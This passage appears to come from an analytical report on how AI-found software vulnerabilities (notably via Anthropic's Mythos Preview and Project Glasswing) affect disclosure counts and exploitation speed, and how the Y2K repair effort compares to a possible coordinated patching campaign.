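Glasswing offers a better test, because some companies got the model and others could not get it. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, compared the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with 267 Chinese companies. The comparison covers the six months on either side of the launch.

The method, called difference-in-differences, uses the comparison companies to estimate what would have happened anyway. Suppose a partner's monthly disclosures rise from 30 to 75, which is 2.5 times, while those of a Chinese company rise from 4 to 5, which is 1.25 times. The method attributes the ratio of the two, a doubling, to access. Mosk's version of this for company *i* in month *t* is:

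log(1 + *N*ᵢₜ) = *α*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *β* × access + error

*N* is the number of vulnerabilities the company disclosed in the month, *α* accounts for the company's usual level, and *δ* accounts for anything that affected every company that month. Access is 1 for a partner that has the model and 0 otherwise, so *β* measures the effect of access. Mosk estimates *β* at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, partners disclosed about 120% more vulnerabilities than they would have if they had followed the Chinese trend, or about 36 more per partner each month.

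Mosk tested several other explanations. Partners might have been releasing a backlog of old reports, but the typical time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests fresh discoveries. The number of flaws found by a partner's own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32. When Mosk set the launch date a year earlier as a test, the effect disappeared.

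The extra flaws were also of many kinds. Memory-safety flaws, which AI can confirm easily because they make a program crash, roughly doubled. So did flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. Rewriting software in Rust would not remove most of this second group.

The estimate's reliability depends on whether Chinese companies are a fair comparison. They are much smaller than the partners on average, and Chinese law requires them to report flaws to a ministry and limits what they can share abroad. Mosk found no sign that these rules or their effects changed around the launch. But when Mosk compared the partners with 26 large companies outside China, the increase was only about 40%, and only one of two statistical tests met the usual threshold for significance.

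That lower figure may be too low for two reasons. Mosk had to stop the comparison in May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June, so it leaves out the period when the partners' disclosures rose most. Outside researchers also moved away from the partners' code once they had to compete with Mythos. Those who had previously worked only on the partners' products reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere, which would have raised the other companies' counts.

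The study measures what Mythos Preview added for companies, most of which already had other AI tools, so it can't show what AI as a whole has done. Partners also got free access to the model and help using it, and the publicity may have led them to put more staff on security. Mosk counts disclosures, which depend on what a company decides to publish as well as what it finds. Within these limits, Mosk saw no slowdown in vendors' repairs and no rise in attacks on the partners' products.

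Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month from all the partners together. The whole catalogue grew by an average of about 5,000 a month over the previous year. If both figures are roughly right, withholding Mythos would not have prevented the surge, because giving it to the partners explains only about a tenth of the increase and most of the rest came from other tools, companies or causes.

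### Are flaws sparse or plentiful?

If flaws are sparse, each repair leaves noticeably fewer for attackers, and a determined campaign could remove most of them. If they are plentiful, an attacker who loses one flaw can find another, and a campaign to remove them one by one might never finish. Bruce Schneier described the question this way in a 2014 essay, but the dispute is older.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla found no clear sign that searching mature software used up its flaws. But in *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found a decline in OpenBSD's flaws after years of careful checking. Lbath and colleagues, who summarise both papers, consider the question still open.

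Fewer discoveries may mean that few flaws remain, or only that people have found most of what their current methods can find. The flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD shows why it is hard to tell which. It was 27 years old in 2026, so it must already have been in the code when Ozment and Schechter published their paper, and it survived another 20 years of inspection.

In a more recent example, Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, according to Pesoli and colleagues. Mythos Preview then identified 271 for the Firefox 150 release, of which the browser's maker, Mozilla, rated 180 high severity. The first search had left many flaws unfound. Some of the extra finds may be due to a more thorough search rather than a better model, because Mozilla had also built a system around the model that ran many searches in parallel, generated tests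 and removed duplicates.

Another way to judge the supply is to see how often different people find the same flaw. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws and two people each find 100 of them independently. On average, 10 of the second person's finds will match the first person's. Someone who didn't know the total could estimate it by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap: 100 × 100 ÷ 10 = 1,000. If more of their finds matched, the estimate would be lower.

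RAND estimated that outsiders rediscovered only 5.7% of its secret flaws within a year, which would suggest a large supply, but Herr and colleagues found 15% to 20%, which would suggest a smaller one. In 2026 the overlap seemed to grow. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, a news item from May, quotes the creator of Linux on the "enormous duplication" in AI-assisted reports and a warning that somebody else has probably found the same bug. VulnCheck counted 2 duplicates on Anthropic's list in early September and 1,670 in early November. Anthropic updates the list in large batches, so the increase may have been less sudden than it looks.

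The calculation doesn't show that flaws are becoming scarce, because it works only if people search independently, and people who use the same AI models don't. Suppose both searchers use a model that can recognise only 150 of the program's 1,000 flaws. If each finds 100 of those 150, they will share about 67, and the formula will give a total of about 150. They would be close to exhausting what that model can find, but the program would still have 850 other flaws that a better model might find.

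Duplicates show that one generation of models may be running out of flaws it can find. This helps defenders against attackers who have the same models, because those attackers would probably also have found any flaw that many searchers find, so repairing it removes a real danger. The remaining 850 flaws become a problem when a stronger model arrives, and a repair campaign that had ended by then would have missed them.

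### Has the surge peaked?

Lbath and colleagues cite three sources for the prediction that the surge will end once AI has searched the existing code. One is a post by Anthropic's Jason Clinton, who also predicted the "vulnerability tsunami", so he expects the surge to get much worse in the near future before it ends. Others, including Stenberg, argue that fixing bugs one at a time doesn't produce bug-free software.

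The decline in reports could also be slow. Lbath and colleagues describe a scenario, based partly on what happened after earlier advances in automated testing, in which AI-credited reports peak and then halve every 10 to 24 months. At the slower rate, reports would still be at a quarter of their peak four years later. They assume a peak and give no evidence that one will come, but their scenario suggests that maintainers could face years of extra work even if the optimists are right.

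The most encouraging signs come from Linux. In August, Torvalds called oversized batches of late fixes the "new normal" and attributed them to AI tools reviewing the code, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. By November, he believed the flood had peaked, according to Hendrix and Faler. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) describes encouraging progress in reducing the kernel's bugs. In BPF, one part of the kernel, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*.

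This is useful evidence from somebody who sees a great deal of code, but it covers one project in one month, and the kernel has far more expert developers than most software. Fixes outnumbered reports, so the BPF developers were catching up, but the code could still have contained many flaws that nobody had reported.

The worldwide count was still rising in October. Less than two weeks into November, it passed 100,000, about 10,000 more than at the end of October. The two totals may use slightly different methods, but they show no sign of a fall.

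Torvalds could still be right about discovery even if the public count keeps growing, because coordinated disclosure delays CVE records. A record published in October may describe a flaw that an AI found in July. In early November, Anthropic alone had about 30,000 findings that it had not made public. Some are false alarms or duplicates, and many will never get a CVE number, but the rest could keep the count rising for months after discovery slows. The number of new, genuine flaws found per hour of searching with the same model on the same code would be a better early sign of a slowdown, but there is no public record of it.

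### New flaws in new code

Even a complete search of today's software would not end the supply of flaws, because developers keep adding code. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) quotes a count of 19,671 changes between versions 7.3 and 7.4 of the Linux kernel, the most on record, in a codebase of more than 31 million lines. Any change can introduce a flaw, although many of these changes are repairs and a larger number of changes need not mean more flaws.

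The evidence on AI-written code is thin and comes mostly from patches. Lbath and colleagues cite an August 2026 report by the password-manager company 1Password, which found that AI-written patches for complex new vulnerabilities often contain defects. They also cite OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair service for selected partners, which had to withdraw only 0.53% of its fixes. These results need not conflict, because the Defense Factory tests its fixes before releasing them and a fix can contain a fault that nobody has noticed yet. Neither result measures how many flaws AI introduces when it writes ordinary features, which make up much more of programming than patches do.

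AI can also catch flaws before software is released. Anthropic reports that many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to check new code before releasing it. If most developers did this with the best available models, attackers using the same models would find far fewer flaws in new software. Companies that write code with AI but don't use AI to check it would add to the supply of flaws.

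## Are attackers exploiting flaws faster than before?

If AI has helped attackers more than defenders, attackers should be exploiting flaws sooner or exploiting more of them. The published figures seem inconsistent. One widely quoted average for the time to exploitation has fallen from 63 days to minus seven, while other measures have hardly changed since 2022.

### Four measures of speed

Suppose the maintainers of the picture-preview library release their fix on 1 March. The CVE record appears on 3 March, a researcher publishes working exploit code on 5 March, and criminals first attack on 8 March.

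| Measure | Preview library | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Patch to first attack | 7 days | It is negative for a zero-day, and more so if the vendor is slow to release a patch |
| Public record to first attack | 5 days | Nobody may notice the first attack until much later |
| Public record to public exploit code | 2 days | It includes code that attackers never use and leaves out code they keep private |
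| Exploited on or before the day of the record? | No | An attack one day early counts the same as one a year early |

### How an average can turn negative

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, uses the first measure. The mean was 63 days for 2018 and 2019, then 44 and 32 days in the next two analyses (Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws*). It was five days for 2023 (SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*), −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025 (Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*).

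A few zero-days can make the mean time from patch to first attack negative. Suppose attackers first use five flaws 2, 5, 8, 10 and 25 days after their patches. The mean is 10 days, and the median, or middle value, is 8. Now add a sixth flaw, which attackers had used for 90 days before its patch. The mean drops to (50 − 90) ÷ 6, or about −7 days, even though attackers were no quicker with the other five. The median falls only to 6.5. If investigators later found that attacks on the sixth flaw began 120 days before its patch, the mean would drop to about −12 and the median would stay the same.

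Mandiant's figure therefore doesn't mean that attackers typically strike a week before the patch. The dates are also rough because, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, victims and vendors often don't disclose when exploitation began, or give only the month or quarter.

Still, a growing share of zero-days probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Duo reports that their share barely changed, from 61% to 62%, while the mean fell from 44 days to 32. In 2023, the share rose to 70% and the mean fell to five days. If the averages for zero-days (*z*) and for other flaws (*n*) had both stayed constant, then 0.62*z* + 0.38*n* = 32 and 0.70*z* + 0.30*n* = 5, which makes *n* about 241 days. But Mandiant found that attackers used nearly all the other flaws of 2023 within six months of the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, so attackers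 probably did get faster.

AI can't explain most of this drop. As Lbath and colleagues point out, the mean time to exploit had already fallen to five days before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual review, Kutscher (2026) does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributes most of them to basic human and organisational failures. Attackers were often exploiting flaws before a patch was released, even without much help from AI. Because the mean is already near zero, AI might have more effect on how many flaws attackers exploit and how many victims they reach than on speed.

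### Measures that have hardly changed

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds a flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities once it has reliable evidence of an attack. Lbath and colleagues measured the time from a flaw's CVE record to its addition to the catalogue. The median was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. In each year, 24% to 30% of the catalogued flaws had been added by the day of their CVE record, with no trend.

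In VulnCheck's larger catalogue, the share of flaws that attackers had exploited on or before the day the flaw's record was published rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 28.96% in 2025 (VulnCheck, *State of Exploitation 2026*, 2026). It fell back to 23.4% in the first half of 2026 (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, 2026). That is about 116 flaws, compared with an average of about 128 per half-year in 2025.

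However, Garrity also found that the median time from record to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. These medians are much longer than those of Lbath and colleagues because Garrity includes flaws that attackers first used years after publication, while Lbath and colleagues count only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days. Quicker attacks on new flaws don't seem to explain the fall, since about 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, close to Garrity's figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

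According to Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the mean time to listing in CISA's catalogue fell from 61 days to 28.5, but the median fell only from 8.5 days to 5. This suggests that very long delays became rarer, a change that Lbath and colleagues would miss because of their 90-day limit.

These figures can all be right. Attackers may be exploiting zero-days for longer before vendors patch them, and older flaws somewhat sooner, while taking about as long as before to attack a typical new flaw. Only faster attacks on typical new flaws would show that AI had shortened the time operators have to install a new patch, and there is little sign of that so far.

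Public exploit code now takes longer to appear. Lbath and colleagues found that in 2026 it appeared a median of five days after a flaw's record, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025. This delay may be a poor guide to the timing of attacks, since Mandiant found no consistent link between when exploit code is released and when attacks occur. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws published in 2025 and found that AI-generated code, some of it useless or misleading, accounted for much of the growth in exploits. About a third of the flaws that ransomware gangs used in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

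### Discovery is not exploitation

Attackers don't seem to be exploiting many more flaws, either. In the first half of 2026, Garrity counted 10% more newly exploited flaws than in the previous six months, while the number of CVE records grew by 45%. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that AI helped to find, or 1.3%, which is about the same as the rate for all flaws. By 9 November, VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, though many of the 442 had not been public for long.

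Mosk also looked at attacks on the Glasswing companies' products. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these companies' published flaws within a month. Afterwards, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese companies. But the number of each month's published flaws that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5.

The share fell because the companies published many more flaws that attackers ignored. To take invented numbers, if the companies publish 1,200 flaws instead of 400 and attackers still use six, the share falls from 1.5% to 0.5%.

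This is some evidence against the fear that publishing more flaws gives attackers more to use. But it doesn't show that Mythos Preview prevented any attacks. If the companies had found flaws that attackers were about to use, the number of zero-days should have fallen, and it didn't. Mosk thinks it could still fall, because attackers had largely developed that summer's zero-days before the launch.

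The sample is also small. Mosk compared three months of exploited flaws, 59 in the Glasswing companies' products and eight in the Chinese companies' products, where investigators usually detect attacks much later. Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established". The results rule out a doubling of attacks on the Glasswing companies' products, but not a moderate increase.

A widely used forecasting system rated the additional flaws about as likely to be exploited as earlier ones. The number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws they expect to give the best return.

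Attackers already had many old flaws to exploit. Cisco's security research group, Talos, found that 32% of the most exploited flaws of 2025 were more than ten years old, according to Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old*. Attackers can also break in without exploiting a software flaw. Kutscher reports that exploits were the most common way in but started only about a third of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. Others began with a deceptive phone call or with access left over from an earlier break-in. A criminal who can still get in by these routes has little reason to spend time on a newly discovered flaw.

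Cisco Talos' *The Q1 vulnerability pulse* (2026) reports "no dramatic spike" in exploited flaws in the first quarter. Yet the group's *A tale of two eras* warns that AI finds flaws much faster than people can patch them. Both can be true, because the backlog of unpatched flaws can grow quickly while attackers exploit no more of them than before. But if attackers lack only time and skilled people, AI agents could make up for that shortage.

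### What attackers can do with AI

In tests, AI has removed much of the delay between a patch and an exploit. Lbath and colleagues cite Anthropic's work, in which Mythos Preview used public patches to write exploits for browser engines within hours. They also cite an Epoch AI test in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only what was public when each came out. Attackers may not need the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents had only a rough idea of what a flaw was about and found it before the patch was public.

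Attackers have also begun to use agents against real victims. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an investment firm's newsletter, describes a report by the security company GreyNoise. On 31 August, one person used a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack a print-management program that schools and offices use. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

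This campaign would hardly change any measure of how fast attackers exploit flaws. It began four days after disclosure, which is about normal for a flaw in CISA's catalogue, and a catalogue lists a flaw once whether it has one victim or 395. The agents mainly enabled one person to attack hundreds of organisations.

Lbath and colleagues also cite a September report by Gambit Security about AI agents breaking into hundreds of online retailers for $25 a target. However, they found no source that attributes a measurable share of all intrusions to AI agents.

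### Are defenders keeping up, or are the attacks still to come?

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the steady figures. Defenders may have coped with more flaws without slowing down. Alternatively, attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale, or may be using it in ways the catalogues miss.

The catalogues miss many exploited flaws. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives 239 for its own catalogue and 82 for CISA's. VulnCheck's decoy computers recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

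But a catalogue that misses some attacks would still show an increase if the share it missed stayed the same. It would fail to show one only if that share grew. This could happen if AI mainly adds attacks on schools and small shops, because CISA's catalogue, as Mosk notes, concentrates on US government networks. However, VulnCheck draws on a much wider range of sources, and its count of early attacks was also steady.

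A bigger problem is that most of the reassuring figures stop too early. Garrity's end in June, Mosk's three-month results cover flaws published up to June, and Lbath and colleagues could follow only records published up to mid-July. In August, Z.ai released GLM 5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building browser exploits. The figures therefore mostly describe a period when only defenders had the best models.

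More recent evidence is less reassuring. On 30 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was "measurably changing" the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. In October, attackers were trying to exploit the PHP flaws before the fix came out. Rapid7's third-quarter figures show that most attacks start within days, according to Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). Because these figures cover only one quarter, they can't show whether attackers have become faster.

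The evidence suggests that discoveries grew much faster than attacks up to the middle of 2026, but it gives little reason to expect that to continue now that attackers have comparable models. Lbath and colleagues followed each record for at least 104 days, so equivalent figures for all the flaws published in October 2026 will not be available before mid-February 2027.

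## What does the year 2000 repair effort show?

If attackers catch up with AI-driven discovery, organisations may have to repair a great deal of software in a short time. The year 2000 (Y2K) effort is the only completed coordinated repair of much of the world's software. In the late 1990s, governments and companies around the world checked and repaired their computer systems before 1 January 2000, when many programs would have begun to misread dates. Very little went wrong on the day, and people still disagree about whether the repairs were the reason.

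### How two missing digits cause an error

In the 1960s and 1970s storage was expensive, so programmers stored years as two digits. An insurer's program might calculate the age of a customer born in 1962 by subtracting 62 from the last two digits of the current year. In 1999 this gives 99 − 62 = 37, which is correct. In 2000 it gives 00 − 62 = −62. The program might then stop, reject the customer, or drop the minus sign and charge the premium for a 62-year-old.

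Programs that dealt with future dates failed before 2000. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Martyn Thomas (2017), a software engineer who led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K work, repeats a story that the shop Marks and Spencer rejected a delivery of tinned meat in the late 1980s. The meat expired in 2000, which the stock system read as 1900, so it seemed to be nearly 90 years out of date. Thomas also describes programs that didn't treat 2000 as a leap year, programs that used the year 99 to mark the end of a file, and personal computers whose clocks jumped back to 1980.

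The most thorough repair was to expand every year to four digits. This was expensive because a company had to change its programs, files and databases together, and coordinate the changes with every business that exchanged data with it.

A cheaper method, called windowing, kept the two digits and added a rule for choosing the century. A program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. In 2000, the insurer's program correctly calculates 2000 − 1962 = 38. But in 2020 it reads the current year as 1920 and calculates the customer's age as −42. Windowing therefore only postponed the failure in systems that stayed in use for another 20 years. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem also warned about systems with different windows. If a company's window ends at 19 and its supplier's ends at 49, the company's system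 reads the year 25 as 1925, while the supplier's reads it as 2025.

Many companies replaced the whole system instead. Thomas recalls that most couldn't resist adding features, so the new systems were often late and companies cut testing short. One Australian utility's hasty replacement left it unable to send accurate bills. It ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it.

The crudest method was to set the computer's clock back to an earlier year. According to the Senate committee, most fixes outside the United States used this method, and these systems still needed a permanent repair later.

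### Who organised the work

Each organisation repaired its own systems. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, divided the job into awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation in its guide *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*. Assessment began with an inventory of systems, which many organisations had never made. The US Defense Department did not know how many critical systems it had. When Thomas addressed 60 IT directors from one large British group, none was confident that they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors.

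Validation meant testing each program, then programs together, and finally whole chains of connected systems. Some companies moved their clocks forward to see what would happen. When the carmaker Chrysler did this at one of its plants in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Organisations also wrote contingency plans, such as doing the work by hand if a computer failed.

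The US government mostly applied pressure and spread information. From May 1997 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) made large agencies report progress every quarter, and most agencies planned to finish by 31 March 1999. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) records that the share of their critical systems ready for 2000 rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999. In February 1998 President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, chaired by John Koskinen, which set up more than 25 working groups for industries such as electricity and telecommunications. The Senate committee began work that April, held 35 hearings and wrote hundreds of letters to companies and agencies. This work helped move the problem from technical staff to top managers.

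The committee thought there was too little time for new regulation, except in industries that already had strong regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, required listed companies to disclose their readiness and took action against brokers that failed to report theirs. Private deadlines mattered too. By 1997 most audit firms had warned clients that they would need proof that their essential systems would work, and the card company Visa prepared to fine banks whose systems rejected cards expiring in 2000.

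Companies were reluctant to tell each other what they had found, because they feared lawsuits, trouble under competition law and the loss of an advantage over rivals. Congress passed two laws in response. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 limited companies' liability for good-faith statements about Y2K and eased some competition rules. According to GAO, large telephone companies then offered to share information with smaller ones, and electricity companies held regional meetings about faults and tests. The Y2K Act of July 1999 discouraged frivolous lawsuits and encouraged companies to fix problems before going to court.

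Most countries started later. About 120 sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, and Koskinen thought half the delegates weren't sure why they were there. In February 1999 the International Y2K Cooperation Center opened with UN sponsorship and World Bank money. It ran conferences, sent out bulletins and linked officials in more than 170 countries. In its final report, the center acknowledges that it made the work of others more efficient but did not solve the problem itself (International Y2K Cooperation Center, 2000).

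Y2K is only a limited precedent for a coordinated campaign. Governments and international bodies spread information and set some dates, but thousands of separate organisations decided what to repair and paid for most of the work.

### What it cost and what still failed

Nobody kept a full account of the spending. The estimates differ widely, even for the same country:

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
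|---|---|---|
| OMB | US federal government, 1996 to 2000 | $8.38 billion |
| US Commerce Department | US government and business | About $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | $150–225 billion |
| John Koskinen | World | About $200 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

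The first figure comes from OMB's *11th Quarterly Report* and is based on agencies' own accounts, so it is probably the most reliable. Koskinen explains in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?*, an interview from January 2000, that he reached the $200 billion by taking the Commerce Department's $100 billion and assuming that the United States had spent about half the world total. All these figures probably overstate the extra cost of Y2K, because they include old systems that companies would have replaced within a few years anyway.

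The Senate committee collected hundreds of reported failures, most of them small and brief. Slot machines stopped at a Delaware racetrack, and doctors and hospitals sent Medicare, the US health programme for older people, more than 50,000 claims dated 1900 or 2099. Thomas mentions a New York video shop that charged a customer $91,250 for keeping a film for 100 years. A faulty repair cut off data from American intelligence satellites for two and a half hours and reduced it for several days.

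The worst case on Thomas's list took much longer to discover. From January 2000, a laboratory system at nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Because of the error, some women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. It was found only when a health visitor noticed that an unusual number of babies had the condition.

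### Was the effort necessary?

John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had predicted in 1999 that little would happen, argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted. He thinks most organisations should have waited for systems to fail and then repaired them ("fix on failure"), except for a few critical systems that have to run continuously.

Quiggin's best-known evidence is Italy. Its official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Italians repaired only their critical systems. Other countries issued travel warnings, yet Italy had no serious trouble. Italy still spent $2.5 billion in 1999, according to figures that Thomas cites, or about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. Telephone lines are a rough guide to how many computers a country had, but if the figures are about right, Italy's experience shows that half the American effort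 was enough. It does not show that the repairs were unnecessary.

The Cooperation Center's own figures contain a better example for Quiggin. Adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, spending ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The Center says some countries relied less on computers, some costs were less visible, and late starters had cheaper tools. These are good reasons to expect a gap, but one this large suggests that some countries could get by with very little repair.

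The experience of small firms also supports Quiggin's argument. The United States had more than 23 million small businesses, many of them unprepared, and few reported failures. The President's Council replied that firms don't report problems they fix quickly. As Quiggin points out, that means fix on failure worked for them. However, it worked partly because software vendors had already corrected their programs under pressure from large customers, and small customers could get the same corrections, often for free. Some merchants who had not installed a free update to their card-payment software charged customers twice.

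Quiggin also argues that failures in 1999 were a fair guide to what 2000 would bring. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999, so their systems were already handling the new dates. The research firm Gartner had expected 35% of failures to occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. The argument is weaker than it looks, because many large organisations had repaired their financial systems by then. In surveys before the new year, more than 70% of companies also said they had already had Y2K faults, although the public knew of hardly any. The surveys show that the defect was common but that companies could usually fix it quickly.

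Engineers reply by pointing to the faults they found. Operators of a Swedish nuclear plant moved its clocks forward in 1998, and the reactor's computers shut it down. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. According to Koskinen, Los Angeles County estimated that about 60% of its computerised systems would have stopped. Tests like these show that the faults were real, but not how long each disruption would have lasted. Staff could have overridden a locked gate within an hour, but a bank could not have repaired millions of lines of faulty code in a weekend. US agencies began coordinated work in 1995 and were still repairing systems in the middle of 1999.

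For embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts and pumps, the evidence favours Quiggin. In late 1998 experts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail, but by the last quarter of 1999 tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001%. The earlier forecast was therefore at least 2,000 times too high. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found date problems in about three.

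Still, somebody had to do the testing to find this out. Koskinen gives the example of lifts, which engineers tested for about a year before concluding that they were safe. Countries that started late could skip that work and concentrate on equipment known to be at risk. Quiggin asks why Australia shouldn't have waited too. That might have been sensible for one country, but if every country had waited, nobody would have tested the lifts or built the repair tools.

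Quiggin's explanation of the overspending is convincing. Managers who waited and then had a failure risked blame and a lawsuit, but nobody would sue them for spending too much. This was especially true in English-speaking countries, where lawsuits are a common way to settle blame, and those countries made the greatest effort. Koskinen inadvertently supports this explanation when he says that no company head could have excused a failure in January 2000 by pointing to how much money the company had saved.

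Most of the people who judged the effort had a stake in the answer. The Senate committee and the President's Council were assessing their own work, Thomas had sold Y2K services, and Quiggin had publicly predicted a non-event. Twenty-five years after the event, Quiggin pointed out in his article *Y2K* that nobody had ever seriously studied the costs and benefits.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Thomas's most serious examples are missiles, reactors and hospital laboratories, and Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed work in advance. They disagree mainly about other systems. Quiggin has the better case on those, provided that somebody notices when a system goes wrong, but in the nine hospitals nobody noticed for months.

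### How AI-found flaws differ

Like Dash, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Anthropic's Mythos Is Here* compares the flood of AI-found flaws to Y2K. It describes a "Y2K-level moment" and recommends a similar national effort. But most of the differences between the two efforts make today's job harder.

| | Year 2000 | AI-found flaws | Better for defenders now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | One date, known decades ahead | No common date | Mostly no |
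| Defect | One family of date errors | Many unrelated kinds of mistake | No |
| Search | Look for every use of a date | No single pattern to look for | No, though AI helps |
| Adversary | None | Criminals and hostile states | No |
| Recurrence | Mostly a single repair | New flaws and new discoveries | No |
| Amount of software | Large | Much larger | No |
| Delivery of fixes | Often machine by machine | Often automatic, over the internet | Yes, where it works |
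| Tools for writing fixes | Programs that corrected dates | AI that can repair many kinds of flaw | Yes, increasingly |

The year 2000 gave everybody the same deadline, and nobody could extend it. Thomas warned in 2017 that the dangers of insecure software would keep growing because no deadline forced anyone to act. Foojay's *Did AI Just Break Software Security For Ever?* (2026), by an employee of a company that sells support for outdated software, argues instead that the mere possibility of disaster made boards and governments spend money before 2000, and that new laws and insurers' demands are having a similar effect now. However, a law requiring companies to report a flaw within 24 hours doesn't set a date for repairing everything else. One advantage of having no common deadline is that organisations can repair the most dangerous systems first and spread the rest of the work over years.

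Y2K repairs also had a definite end. In January 1997 the British standards body BSI published four rules for how software should handle dates, and auditors and customers could ask whether a system met them. Finding the dates was tedious because, as The New York Review of Books explained at the time, programmers had buried them in many obscure ways. But once engineers had checked every date in a program, they were done. By contrast, no test can show that a program has no vulnerabilities left, so no government could report that 99.9% of its systems were free of them.

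The most important difference from the date problem is that attackers exploit vulnerabilities deliberately. This weakens the case for fixing software only after it fails, because intruders try to go unnoticed and the theft of medical records can't be reversed the way a wrong bill can be corrected. Starting late is also riskier. Countries that waited until 1999 got cheaper tools and better information, and the date problem did not get worse while they waited. A company that waits now may also get better tools, but attackers could break in first.

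Having an adversary also makes secrecy necessary. Before 2000, organisations could publish lists of faulty equipment. The US Food and Drug Administration's website on medical devices and laboratory equipment received about 317,000 inquiries in 18 months. A public list of unpatched hospital equipment would now help criminals choose their targets. Legal protection like that Congress gave in 1998 would still make companies more willing to share information, but they would have to share much of it privately.

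Quiggin recommended vigorous repair of critical systems and watchfulness elsewhere. Part of that advice still applies. Attackers use only a small share of published flaws, so it would make little sense to treat them all as equally urgent. But attackers choose which flaws to use, and can switch to others when defenders repair the obvious ones.

After January 2000, governments could close the bodies they had set up for the year 2000 problem. The Senate committee closed on 29 February and the Cooperation Center planned to close the next day, although errors will return when some date windows end and when certain computer clocks run out in 2038. A body that dealt with AI-found flaws could not close so soon, because developers keep adding flaws and better models keep finding old ones.

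There is also much more software to repair now, and organisations depend on it more closely. Thomas attributes the quiet start to 2000 partly to systems being less interdependent than people had feared, so a failure in one place seldom spread. By 2017 Thomas thought companies had removed much of this slack to save money and were relying more on identical components.

Fixes are much easier to deliver today than they were in 1999. A phone maker can send an update to millions of customers overnight, whereas back then a technician often had to visit the machine. Even so, the median time to patch a flaw fully is 43 days, according to figures from the telecoms company Verizon that Foojay quotes. Remote updating also doesn't help with end-of-life software, because its maker no longer issues fixes.

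Better tools made Y2K repairs much cheaper. In 1996, repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected a shortage of programmers to push the price above $4. Instead, it fell to a few cents because automatic tools became very good at finding and correcting dates. At three cents a line instead of $1.50, repairing a 500,000-line accounting program would cost $15,000 instead of $750,000.

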